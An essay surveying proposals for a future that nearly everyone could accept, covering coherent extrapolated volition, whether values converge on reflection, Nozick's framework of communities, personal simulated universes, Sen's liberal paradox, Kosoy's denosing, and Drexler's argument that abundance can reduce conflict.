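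*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a May 2026 forum post about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), gives an extreme example of how the order in which someone gains knowledge and abilities could affect their final values. In the example, Hitler gains perfect knowledge first, realises that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and gives up his antisemitism. If he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent because he foresaw that learning could change his values.

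Some readers of the post rejected the example. One argued that learning changes the self, so a Hitler who refuses to learn from the facts hasn't been through the process. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay already allows for unpredictable results, because the system is supposed to consider all the ways a person's reflection might go and look for what those outcomes have in common.

The second reply defends the proposal better, but it makes agreement harder to find, because nearly everyone would have to keep a value across nearly every order in which they might have learned things. The same reader conceded that Yudkowsky does not explain how to weigh the different outcomes.

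In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that we can't keep trying forever to approximate the person we would become in ideal conditions, and that we have to actively create ourselves, often in the here and now. If Fred could become several different people by equally good reasoning, asking what his ideal self wants won't tell him which one to become.

Actual people may not care what their idealised selves want. Forethought suspects that most people would find the question confusing, assume that reflection would leave their views unchanged, or see the idealised self as alien. Suppose it's your partner's birthday, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above anyone else's. You would probably still buy a present. Hearing the arguments might not help, because you might not understand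 them, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would struggle to understand an argument about online privacy.

Even if everyone's idealised selves endorsed the same world, actual people might find it unacceptable. Yudkowsky prefers preventing things to steering people, which reduces this danger because a system that mostly prevents disasters requires people to accept less.

### Whether people would end up in the same place

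The best reason to expect agreement is that many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought accepts this and expects advanced AI to correct many factual and reasoning errors, but still doubts that people would agree.

One reason people agree today is that they have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Today's agreement may also come partly from outside pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when, after intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

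Forethought also points out that people would have to answer many separate questions the same way. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They might also differ in whether they trust initial intuitions or simple theories when they reflect, and in how far they are willing to move from their starting views. Removing factual errors and contradictions doesn't settle any of these differences.

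Even if there is an objective moral truth, people might not converge on it in practice. Forethought thinks most people would probably find it very weird. They might learn it and not act on it. If believing it would force them to act, they might prefer not to learn it.

Carlsmith makes a related point in *An even deeper atheism*, an essay about Yudkowsky's fear that a powerful AI system with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing. If slight differences matter that much, Carlsmith asks, why wouldn't the differences between people matter too? He borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share the stations from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it makes no difference which train you take for that stretch. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, followers of religious and utilitarian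 moralities agree about theft and charity, but might want completely different things if they had unlimited power.

Carlsmith calls the idea that people would robustly converge after reflection a convenient and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. Some of his friends would be content with a future of perfect experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky considers a disaster. Classical and negative utilitarians often have similar backgrounds and styles of thinking, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, want nothing to exist. Many people's values are also partial, in that Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, though they might lose these attachments after reflection.

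Both arguments are mostly about ideal worlds. Forethought asks whether people would agree on a future that achieves most of the value it possibly could, and Carlsmith asks what happens when someone pursues their values as hard as possible. Two utilitarians with different theories of happiness would fail Forethought's test, but they might both accept a world with plenty of each kind. Carlsmith also thinks a great many people, given the power to pursue their values this way, would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. A negative utilitarian is harder to satisfy, because someone who prefers an empty universe to any amount of suffering may not find any inhabited world acceptable.

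### Whether cruelty survives reflection

Hostile preferences, like the sadist's, are harder still. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to care about being nice, and that the rest might vote for a rule that let anyone create innocent beings and torture them. Yudkowsky considered this a real possibility and refused to rule it out in advance, since fixing the result would defeat the purpose of asking humanity. (Arbital later suggested a fallback procedure for this case.)

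In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applies the question to a single ruler. He imagines that Putin could have anything he wanted, no longer had to worry about losing power, and could make himself wiser. Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things, but guesses that Putin would then create a world full of flourishing people.

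Habryka argues that much of what looks like cruelty in a dictator comes from the demands of staying in power. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to pay them off and crush rivals, whatever he personally wants. Putin probably enjoys admiration, but his admirers don't need to suffer for him to have it. He also has friends, people he loves and a country he wants to see prosper.

Habryka takes revenge more seriously but expects it to be limited. Someone who hates Bob might torture him forever on Earth while billions of other people flourished elsewhere. To do as much harm as the rest of the future did good, that person would have to create vast numbers of new victims, and Habryka thinks very few people would want that. In effect, this argument treats revenge as a satiable preference, which limited resources can satisfy almost completely.

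Commenters raised several objections below the post. Ruthenis, whose earlier essay was hopeful about what people have in common, replied that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that many like having a group towards whom cruelty is acceptable. A religious zealot might want sinners to burn in hell because they think a just world would include this, and might still want it after losing their belief in God. Ruthenis wasn't sure how many of these preferences would survive reflection, but considered a future under Putin worse, on average, than human extinction.

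Habryka answered that cruelty could be a normal part of human values and still be something that people reliably give up when they think about it. Another reader described someone whose hatred is so obsessive that no amount of suffering is enough, so they keep making more copies of Bob to hurt. Habryka thought that sounded like a dysfunctional loop, which few people would endorse. The reader replied that such a person would see that reflection might lead them to spare Bob, and would take care to reflect in a way that prevented this. This is the same problem as Hitler protecting his hatred, and it suggests that a person's worst values can influence how they reflect.

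Several readers worried that Putin wouldn't reflect on his values at all. Habryka found this hard to imagine, because Putin knows intelligence is useful and would have centuries to acquire more. But as one reader pointed out, Putin could become much more intelligent without ever questioning what he wants.

The same thread credits the AI safety writer Wei Dai with a broader version of this worry. Wei Dai thinks that people who suspect they are confused about morality, and are eager to reason their way out, are common among moral philosophers but rare elsewhere. On this view, most people adopt whatever moral beliefs earn them status in their group, and those beliefs feel to them like plain facts. If so, more intelligence might mainly make them better at competing for status. This competition may only affect what people say they value, and underneath they may care somewhat about others. But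 Wei Dai notes that caring a little has not stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good outcome. Habryka compares a future shaped by Putin with an empty universe, or with one shaped by an animal or an AI system acting on its own, and says that people may well diverge radically when they reflect. One critic in the thread would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka and this critic could agree about everything Putin would do and still disagree about whether to let him do it.

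Whether nearly everyone could accept the same world depends largely on how many people would keep their hostile preferences. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would still hurt others for no strategic reason, even if they felt perfectly secure. One commenter guessed that about 1 per cent have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and another guessed that fewer than 5 per cent would want suffering on a large scale. These guesses are about different things, and nobody offered data for any of them.

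If the true figure is 1 per cent, "almost everyone" can leave these people out, but if it is 50 per cent, the project fails. The post presents groups as more promising than single rulers, because kind people would want good things for everyone and selfish people might not object if they were left alone. That seems right for people who are indifferent to others, but sadists would object.

### What evidence could bear on the dispute

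Habryka's account implies that rulers should become less cruel as they become more secure. One reader of the post objected that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal once nobody could restrain them. Another replied that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a coup, so it's unclear that he ever felt safe. Hereditary rulers with comfortable lives may be a better test. A commenter on the May post looked at some examples and thought that about half had ruled well, while nobles had gained control of the rest. Someone else replied that people have long excused kings by blaming their advisers. A proper study would have to choose the rulers before looking at how they behaved, and measure how secure each one was.

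Billionaires' giving is a weaker test of whether people become more generous once their needs are met. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars, which would bring in 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about 50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. This doesn't suggest that abundance alone makes people altruistic, although billionaires still compete with one another and few of them have spent decades reflecting on their values.

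Other parts of the dispute would be easier to study. Researchers could ask people who have lost their faith whether they still want sinners to suffer. If most don't, the wish for hell probably depended on the belief, as Habryka expects. Habryka also suggested surveying people about whether they would want to keep believing things that are false. Experimenters could test whether order matters by giving two randomly chosen groups the same arguments in different orders and comparing their conclusions.

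Any such experiment would last for days or perhaps years, but the proposal concerns what people would want after far more thought than anyone has ever done. A wide gap between the two groups at the end would count against Yudkowsky's view, but if they ended up close together, Forethought could reply that they had barely begun to reflect and might still diverge.

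## Giving each person a world of their own

If people would still disagree no matter how much they reflected, they might be able to live apart, as Ruthenis suggested for the commenter and the flatworm. Other writers have proposed detailed designs for this, from small voluntary communities to a simulated universe for every person.

Together, these communities or universes would still be one world, so someone might be comfortable at home and still find the whole arrangement unacceptable because of what happens elsewhere.

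### Communities that anyone may leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including the people in it, by imagining it. Those people have the same power, so each of them can stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they think would last if everyone there were also free to leave.

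You couldn't make yourself an absolute monarch, because your subjects would all leave for a copy of your world without you in it. Nozick argues that worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers, so each person would end up receiving the full value of what they contributed unless all the members agreed to share things differently. He calls these arguments intuitive and doesn't prove that any stable world exists.

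In reality we can't create the neighbours we want. The closest equivalent is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members will have them, and can leave when they wish. Nozick calls this the framework. The only thing everyone has to share is the rule that nobody may force their vision of the good life on others, which a minimal state enforces. Communities can differ in everything else. A community may restrict which books circulate or require its members to share everything equally, and it doesn't have to let members stay if they opt out of the sharing.

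Nozick's main argument is that people differ too much for one society to suit them all. He asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, among many others. If one kind of community were best for everyone, he thinks the framework would still be the best way to find it, because people would leave the communities they disliked and copy the ones that worked.

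He doesn't promise anyone their ideal. There would be a limited number of communities, and most people would have to settle for the one that came closest to what mattered most to them. Communities might also conflict with one another. Moving costs money, finding out what other places are like takes effort, and some communities might keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Alexander, 2014) describes much the same utopia. Alexander invented it for a role-playing game before he knew of Nozick's. He saw his version as the culmination of liberal principles, while Nozick saw his as the culmination of libertarian ones and the blogger Mencius Moldbug saw his as the culmination of conservative ones. It is encouraging that people with such different politics arrived at similar designs, but three political theorists are a small and unusual sample.

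Alexander's version consists of many small nations with their own laws, and a world government called UniGov. According to the essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, UniGov can override a nation's sovereignty, but only to make sure that every society respects the right to leave. Without that right, a nation could enslave people or oppress its minorities. The right is worth less to someone who would lose their parents and friends by leaving.

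### A universe for each person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) takes separation much further in *Personal Universes*. He thinks it is probably impossible to merge everyone's preferences without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes giving each person a simulated universe indistinguishable from reality. A superintelligent AI would keep adjusting each universe to its inhabitant's values. People could be kings, face dangers that seemed real, or undo actions they regretted.

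People would share only the physical reality outside the simulations, where another superintelligent system would divide up the resources. They could visit each other, or live together in one universe if they agreed on a set of values for it. A shared universe would suit each of them less well, so Yampolskiy would give them the option of a "divorce".

Giving each person their own world removes several practical problems with Nozick's framework, since moving would be easy and people could create their neighbours. It might also resolve some rival claims. Two collectors could each own every Roman coin with a portrait of Caesar, and two religious communities could each have the same holy site to themselves.

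Giving each person a simulated world only works if they are satisfied with a copy of what they want. A pilgrim may want to pray where a prophet actually stood. Yampolskiy suggests that it may be best for people to forget that they are in a simulation. The pilgrim then wouldn't notice the difference, but still wouldn't be praying where the prophet stood. Similarly, a parent usually wants their actual child to be happy, not a simulated one. If parent and child share a universe, they have to compromise again.

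*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) combines separate utopias with extrapolated preferences. Each person would have an AI system, called an Advocate, to represent them and build the utopia they would want after reflection. People could also pool their resources to share one. Other AI systems would enforce baseline rules everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, this doesn't require different people's extrapolated preferences to agree. But it still needs a single answer for each person, which reflection may not provide.

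### People who care how others live

All these designs work well when people want different things for their own lives, but they can't fully satisfy meddling preferences, such as the pizza lover's objection to seafood even when it's far away.

Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be less well satisfied. This exception can include people who wish others no harm. For example, a believer who wants blasphemy to stop everywhere wants blasphemers to live in universes that suit them less well. Yampolskiy also worries that some people would try to sabotage universes they disapproved of.

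Nozick distinguishes people who want a community of their own kind to exist, people who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and people who would force everyone into it. The first two groups can support his framework, but the third will oppose it until everyone agrees with them. He replies to the third group that being unhappy because nonconformists exist somewhere in your country is different from being harmed by them. He thinks the members of a small community may set stricter rules, because they can't avoid seeing what offends them.

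*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* sums up liberalism as the rule that people may do as they like so long as they harm nobody. Under that rule, whether blasphemy is allowed depends on whether offence counts as harm. Nozick may be right that it doesn't, but a believer may accept that they aren't entitled to a world without blasphemers and still find a world with blasphemers in it intolerable.

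If few people feel this way about distant strangers, separation could still satisfy almost everyone. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks that most people don't care much about what happens far away from them, although some pretend to. She would rather accept things she dislikes happening elsewhere than let other people control her life. She asks what would happen if most people were disgusted by gay sex and wanted it to stop everywhere. Roko points out that most conflicts are between people who live near each other, and that people rarely start vendettas against someone on another continent. Both arguments are plausible for personal quarrels, but religious and political movements often care about people on other continents.

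### Sen's theorem

Sen proved in 1970 that when people have meddling preferences, even a very small amount of individual freedom can conflict with what everyone wants. He showed that no rule for ranking a society's options can meet three conditions at once. The rule must yield a best option whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher. And at least two people must each be able to decide alone between some pair of options, such as sleeping on their back or their front.

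His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. The three possible outcomes are that Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

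Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it instead.

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does.

1. Prude prefers that nobody reads it to reading it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
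3. Both prefer that Prude reads it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

The result is a cycle, with "Prude" above "Lewd", "Lewd" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Prude". Whichever outcome we choose, the rule ranks another one above it.

In this example, the two people's rights have exactly one option in common, that nobody reads the book. If they have the right to decide between the same two options, the rule fails as soon as they disagree. Nozick's book covers the remaining case, where their rights have no option in common. Person A ranks four options W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and has the right to decide between X and Y. Person B ranks them Y, Z, W, X and has the right to decide between Z and W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z. Person A's right puts X above Y and person B's puts Z above W, so the combined ranking is circular, with W above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and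 Z above W.

The conflict between Prude and Lewd depends on their meddling preferences. If each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object.

Suppose Prude and Lewd live in separate communities. Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, but both would have preferred a world in which only Prude read it. The arrangement is therefore inefficient, but both could still find it acceptable, since Lewd has the book and Prude may be able to tolerate that. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants both freedom and efficiency, but less of a problem for someone who wants a world that almost everyone can accept.

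Other definitions of freedom lead to similar problems. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account, a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily with their choices. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, argues that this definition is similar enough to Sen's condition to produce a version of the same paradox.

The conflict can remain even when we take into account that people see the same events differently. Some theorists had hoped this would avoid it. Prude may think of the novel as filth and Lewd may think of it as literature, so perhaps they aren't choosing between the same options. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) describes how the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem in 2019 to rights that depend on each person's own way of describing the world, and proved that these rights can still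 conflict with unanimous preference.

Like Sen's theorem, this result shows that some combinations of preferences cause the conflict, but not how common those combinations are. Sen's critics could try to exclude meddling preferences, but Mapping Ignorance considers that unrealistic, since many social problems exist precisely because some people object to what others do.

### Rights as limits, and rights people can give up

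Nozick thinks the paradox comes from treating a right as a power to determine part of society's ranking. In his view, rights limit the options before anyone ranks them. If you have the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and choose Massachusetts, the options in which you live in New York are no longer available. Society can then choose among the rest.

On this account, Prude declines to read the book, Lewd reads it, and society has nothing left to decide. This avoids the cycle, but both would still have preferred that Prude read it instead of Lewd. Nozick accepts that people's free choices can have results like this, and doesn't think such results give anyone else a reason to interfere.

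The philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply was to let people give up their rights when using them would backfire. In his example, as described in Mapping Ignorance, Alice would rather marry Bob than Charlie, but would rather marry Charlie than stay single. Bob would most like to stay single, but would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. Charlie doesn't mind what happens. Alice has the right to choose between marrying Charlie and everyone staying single, and Bob has the right to choose between marrying Alice and everyone staying single.

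If Bob insists on staying single, Alice will marry Charlie, which is the outcome Bob likes least. Under Gibbard's rule, a person gives up a right when using it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to something they like no better than the option they turned down. So Bob marries Alice, which they both prefer to her marrying Charlie.

Under the same rule, Prude gives up the right not to read the book, because using that right would mean that Lewd reads it. Lewd has no such reason to give up a right, so Prude reads the book. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, so it is efficient. But if they made a real agreement to do this, someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book and that Lewd hadn't borrowed it. A right to choose your own reading is meant to prevent that kind of supervision, among other things.

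### Ignoring preferences about other people's experiences

Kosoy suggested that a powerful AI system could give everyone a private utopia, and that nobody would be able to simulate another existing person without their consent. A reader asked what would happen if millions of people wanted to simulate the same person to punish them. If the system combined everyone's preferences, those millions might outvote the victim. Kosoy's reply addresses the preferences themselves.

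Her solution is called denosing, because it removes "nosy" preferences. It divides an outcome into your own experiences, everyone else's experiences, and facts that nobody can observe directly. Your denosed utility function then scores the outcome as if other people's experiences were whatever you would like best:

denosed score = the highest score you would give to any outcome in which your own experiences and the unobserved facts stayed the same

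Suppose the pizza lover loses two points if other people eat seafood, wherever they eat it, and another four from having to smell it. In a world without pizza, the pizza lover would score 2 if nobody else ate seafood, but people do, so the score is 0. The seafood lover feels the same way about pizza.

| World | Pizza lover | Pizza lover, denosed | Seafood lover | Seafood lover, denosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
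| No seafood anywhere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| No pizza anywhere | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared canteen | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Separate kitchens | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

After denosing, the smell in the canteen still counts because it is part of the pizza lover's own experience, but the objection to distant seafood no longer counts. So both people now give separate kitchens the highest possible score.

Kosoy would then have the AI system work out two bargains. For the first, it would use the denosed scores and assume that everyone dies if they fail to agree. She chose this outcome because she expects a badly designed AI system to kill everyone. In this example, the first bargain gives them separate kitchens. The second uses their original scores and starts from the outcome of the first, so each of them is guaranteed a score of at least 8.

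Meddling preferences can affect the second bargain, but only when both sides benefit. Suppose the pizza lover hates squid most of all, and the seafood lover barely cares about it. The seafood lover is appalled by pineapple on pizza, which the pizza lover can do without. They could agree that one gives up squid and the other gives up pineapple, and each would end with a score of perhaps 9.

Denosing matters more when someone meddles more intensely. Suppose the pizza lover finds distant seafood so offensive that they value separate kitchens at only 1, and the only alternative is a world without seafood. The seafood lover still values separate kitchens at 8 and a world without seafood at 0. One common bargaining rule chooses the outcome, or the lottery between outcomes, that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. If death counts as 0 for both, this rule gives a four in nine chance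 of a world without seafood. With denosing, they get separate kitchens for certain, because any chance of losing seafood would leave the seafood lover below 8.

This protects the seafood lover but leaves the pizza lover with a score of 1. If 6 is the lowest acceptable score, the pizza lover can't accept the outcome of denosing. Someone who wants to stop blasphemy everywhere would be in the same position. Kosoy's procedure settles whose preferences should give way, and it can do that fairly even if it doesn't reconcile the two people.

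The result also depends on what exactly the pizza lover objects to. Ruthenis's original character was offended by *knowing* that seafood exists. Knowledge is part of a person's own experience, so denosing doesn't remove the two-point loss, and separate kitchens still score 8. The system could raise the score to 10 by hiding the existence of seafood from the pizza lover, but the pizza lover might not want to be deceived.

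One reader noticed a more serious gap. Someone could want an experience that includes a complete simulation of another person suffering. Denosing doesn't change a person's own experiences, so it wouldn't remove the simulated victim. Kosoy hopes that a future version of the mathematics will treat what happens inside such simulations as outside the control of the person who wants them, but she hasn't worked out whether this is possible.

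### Children

A right to leave protects adults who know about it and can use it. A child who grows up in a closed community may not know there is anywhere else to go, or may believe that only evil people leave.

Alexander accepts that his solution for children is imperfect. In a passage that Roko quotes, UniGov enforces strict laws on how people raise children, and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave. This is reasonable, but it gives UniGov a much larger role than making sure people can leave. Some parents consider it essential to raise their children in their faith without competing influences, and they would see the compulsory class as an attack on one of their core values. If UniGov exempted these parents, it would fail those of their children who would want to leave.

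Simulated utopias could avoid the problem by having no children. One set of rules for such a utopia, by the same writer as the short story *everything is okay*, allows copies of existing people but no children, because the writer found the question of children too hard to work out. Many people would not accept a world where they could never have children, however pleasant it was.

### People made to fit someone else's utopia

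A personal universe needs other inhabitants unless its owner wants to be alone. Yampolskiy mentions filling one with characters who have no experiences, so that nobody is mistreated, but then the owner has no real company. If the characters do have experiences, they also have interests, and the universe is no longer private in any morally important sense.

Nozick saw a version of this problem in his thought experiment. You could imagine people whose greatest wish was to live in your world as "abject slaves", and they would never leave. He therefore forbids imagining a world so that its inhabitants are bound to want to live there, or giving them a personal history that you know will produce that wish. An AI system that understood where people's wishes come from could get around a ban on specifying them directly, but it would find the second restriction much harder to satisfy, because it would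 know the likely effect of almost any history it chose.

Roko considers a man who wants to live in a volcano surrounded by adoring women who are part cat. The women would consent, although they could have had better lives elsewhere. Roko is reluctant to ban creating them because they might have enjoyed their lives, and suggests requiring informed consent and perhaps testing how much of a created being's life is miserable. These rules would prevent the worst abuse, but a person's consent is weak evidence that their life is good if someone designed them to consent.

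Kosoy would count only the people alive when the AI system starts, so later beings would have to rely on those people caring about them. She accepts that some of the people counted would create low-status people to dominate, which could be bad, but she still prefers this to extinction.

### Bob and the heretic

The most detailed objection to ELYSIUM comes from Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if a powerful AI system successfully pursued a given goal. In the discussion of Roko's proposal, Cederborg assumes that every rule works perfectly and that each Advocate represents its client exactly.

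Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it matters greatly to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics wherever they live. He would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering, but Steve is a heretic, and Bob thinks punishing him is more important than avoiding suffering. Bob isn't a sadist, so a ban on enjoying cruelty would not affect him.

ELYSIUM's rules prevent Bob's Advocate from torturing anyone, and any being it creates must enthusiastically consent to existing. The Advocate therefore creates OldSteve, the person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He suffers terribly because of how his mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified. The Advocate can make as many slightly different copies of OldSteve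 as it likes.

Roko first replied that the AI systems enforcing the rules would be as powerful as the Advocates. This doesn't answer the objection, because Bob's Advocate hasn't broken any rules. Roko then suggested that the baseline rules could come from negotiations assisted by AI. (Cederborg thinks the starting point for such negotiations could itself favour people who want to hurt others.)

Roko next proposed a veto that uses up resources. If Bob puts some resources into a simulation, Steve can stop it by giving up the same amount, and both lose what they put in. Roko hoped this would encourage people to negotiate. Cederborg replied that ten people with modest needs could use nine of their ten shares to wipe out nine people they disliked, and live comfortably on what was left. They could also threaten others into changing how they live. Roko would ban such threats, but a group that was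 happy to carry them out could attack without threatening first.

Roko also proposed a "cosmic block", which would let Steve hide his existence from other utopias, apart from a few tests such as whether anyone in his utopia was being tortured. If Bob's Advocate didn't know that Steve existed, it couldn't want to punish him. Cederborg pointed out that Bob might already know Steve, or know people whom Steve had influenced. To remove every clue, the system would have to erase many memories, including conversations about Steve, which would make it harder to work out what Bob would want on reflection. Even then, the Advocate would still want to find any heretics who existed.

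Roko recognised that the block might not be enough, because Bob's Advocate could create someone like Steve and mistreat them instead. He drew on Alexander's rule for children and suggested that OldSteve should get an honest education and the option to leave. But OldSteve already understands his situation and wants to exist anyway.

Nozick's ban on designing people to want the life you have planned for them would do better, because it would rule out OldSteve. But Nozick thought he could add a new restriction whenever someone found a loophole, which only works if the number of loopholes is limited. Cederborg's main point is that a system much more intelligent than the people who wrote the rules will find loopholes they can't foresee.

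Cederborg would therefore give Steve some influence over which preferences about him any powerful AI system adopts. Roko expects this to cause more conflict than giving people control over separate places, but admits that he has no fully satisfactory answer himself. With Cederborg's safeguard, Steve could stop Bob's Advocate from wanting to punish him. Bob would then consider his Advocate unethical, and if having an ethical Advocate is one of his core values, he would find his own utopia unacceptable.

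## Making everyone better off through abundance and trade

Keeping people apart did not stop Bob from wanting to punish Steve. Drexler keeps everyone in a shared world and asks what would happen if they had far more resources. With a thousand times today's resources, fighting over them would not be worth the risk, and almost everyone could end up better off than now. Other writers add that people with different moral views could trade, each giving way on what matters less to them.

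### Why a thousandfold increase changes the odds

Drexler expects the increase in resources to come from AI systems that automate research and production, but the argument doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each hold one unit of resources. While the total stays at 2, whatever A gains, B loses. If the total grows by half, to 3, and A takes 90 per cent of it, B has only 0.3, much less than before. Drexler's 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares this with a thousandfold increase. A could then take 90 per cent of the 2,000 units, and B would still have 200 times as much as today.

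A might still prefer to take everything. Drexler's reply relies on diminishing returns, which the talk models by setting someone's utility equal to the logarithm of their resources. In base 10, each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

Suppose A can accept half of the new total or try to seize all of it, and a failed attempt leaves A with the one unit they have now.

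| | No growth | 50 per cent growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total resources | 2 | 3 | 2,000 |
| Utility of half | 0 | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Utility of everything | 0.30 | 0.48 | 3.30 |
| Chance of success at which A breaks even | 0% | 37% | 91% |
| The same chance if A's utility is linear | 0% | 25% | 50% |

With thousandfold growth, A needs a 91 per cent chance of success to break even, because 0.91 times 3.30 is about the 3.00 that A could have had safely. If failure would leave A with a tenth of a unit, the break-even chance rises to 93 per cent. If failure would leave A with nothing, no risk is worth taking, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. Drexler concludes that A does best to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone else.

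Taking everything adds 0.30 to A's utility in all three columns, because it always doubles what A has. So in this model, growth increases what A would risk by fighting but doesn't reduce the gain from winning. If A would still have 200 units after failing, a 70 per cent chance of success would be enough.

Drexler thinks that real people would care even less about the second half than the logarithm implies. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) gives the example of someone with an income of $100,000 a year, who would care far more about doubling it than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. The logarithm treats these as equal gains, but either of the larger sums would change that person's life.

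This only works if people look at the whole increase at once, from where they stand today. At 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the world economy's past growth rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. Someone who considers only one year's growth would gain by trying to seize everything, even with a 5 per cent chance of success, if failure meant losing only that year's growth. Drexler therefore wants governments to understand the prospect and have draft agreements ready before the growth happens. Once both sides are used to being rich, the windfall no longer makes the rest seem unimportant.

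An agreement would also have to survive large inequalities. Drexler imagines billionaires staying on top and building starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. The poor might reasonably worry about what the starship owners could do to them. Drexler answers that purely defensive systems could protect each side whatever the other owned, but the essay asserts this and leaves the details for another time. This claim matters because a party that can attack at little risk has less reason to share.

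### Satiable and linear preferences

Someone with satiable preferences, who wants good health, a comfortable home and time with their family, might need only 100 units. Half of the thousandfold total is ten times that, so they would gain almost nothing from the other half even if they were certain to win it.

Someone with linear preferences always values twice the resources about twice as much. They would rather fight for everything than accept half whenever their chance of winning is above about 50 per cent. Further growth never raises the chance of winning they would need, whereas for someone with logarithmic utility it keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

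If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, an equal split will satisfy A only if A's utility is logarithmic. If it is linear, B could still avoid a war by offering A slightly more than 1,600 units. B would keep nearly 400 and be far better off than today. Linear preferences therefore undermine the prediction that the strong will settle for an equal share. B's position also becomes much worse if A is almost certain to win.

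Most people probably have both kinds of preference. Forethought represents this with the formula U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what someone spends on themselves, y is what they spend on a cause, and f(x) rises more and more slowly as x grows. Suppose someone values spending on themselves more than spending on the cause until they have spent 100 units on themselves. With one unit, they spend it all on themselves. With 1,000 units, they give the cause 900, and with 2,000 they give it 1,900.

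This complicates Drexler's argument. The person looks satiable today, but a thousandfold increase in resources would satisfy their ordinary wants and leave them to pursue the linear one, their cause. They would then have a strong reason to want their rival's share, because it would more than double what they could give to the cause.

Linear preferences can also be selfish. Forethought gives the examples of wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wanting ever more shrines to oneself. (A desire for rank is even harder to satisfy, since abundance cannot put everyone first.) Nobody knows how common these linear preferences would be, and present behaviour is little guide because hardly anyone today makes choices about resources on the scale of a galaxy.

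### Wishes about the whole world

The reader of Arbital's article who thought that preferences about the world almost always compete had already responded to an argument like Drexler's. The reader accepted that growth could end most conflict between people who just want happy, normal lives, but not between people with preferences about the world at large.

Suppose one person wants as much untouched wilderness as possible and another wants as many happy people as possible. Even with a thousand planets, they would still have to decide how to use each one. If they split the planets equally, each would get vastly more of what they want than exists today, but only half of what they would get with all the planets. Their conflict over the planets is therefore a weak objection to the claim that both could be better off than now, but a much stronger objection to the claim that both could have nearly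 the best world possible.

Some wishes about the whole world aren't for more of anything. A believer who wants no blasphemy anywhere gains nothing from extra planets, and may be worse off because people will have more places to blaspheme. Drexler doesn't claim that abundance would remove every source of conflict, and acknowledges that religion, ethnicity and old grievances now drive wars in their own right. Drexler also expects the effects of competition for resources to persist indefinitely, even if the competition itself vanished completely.

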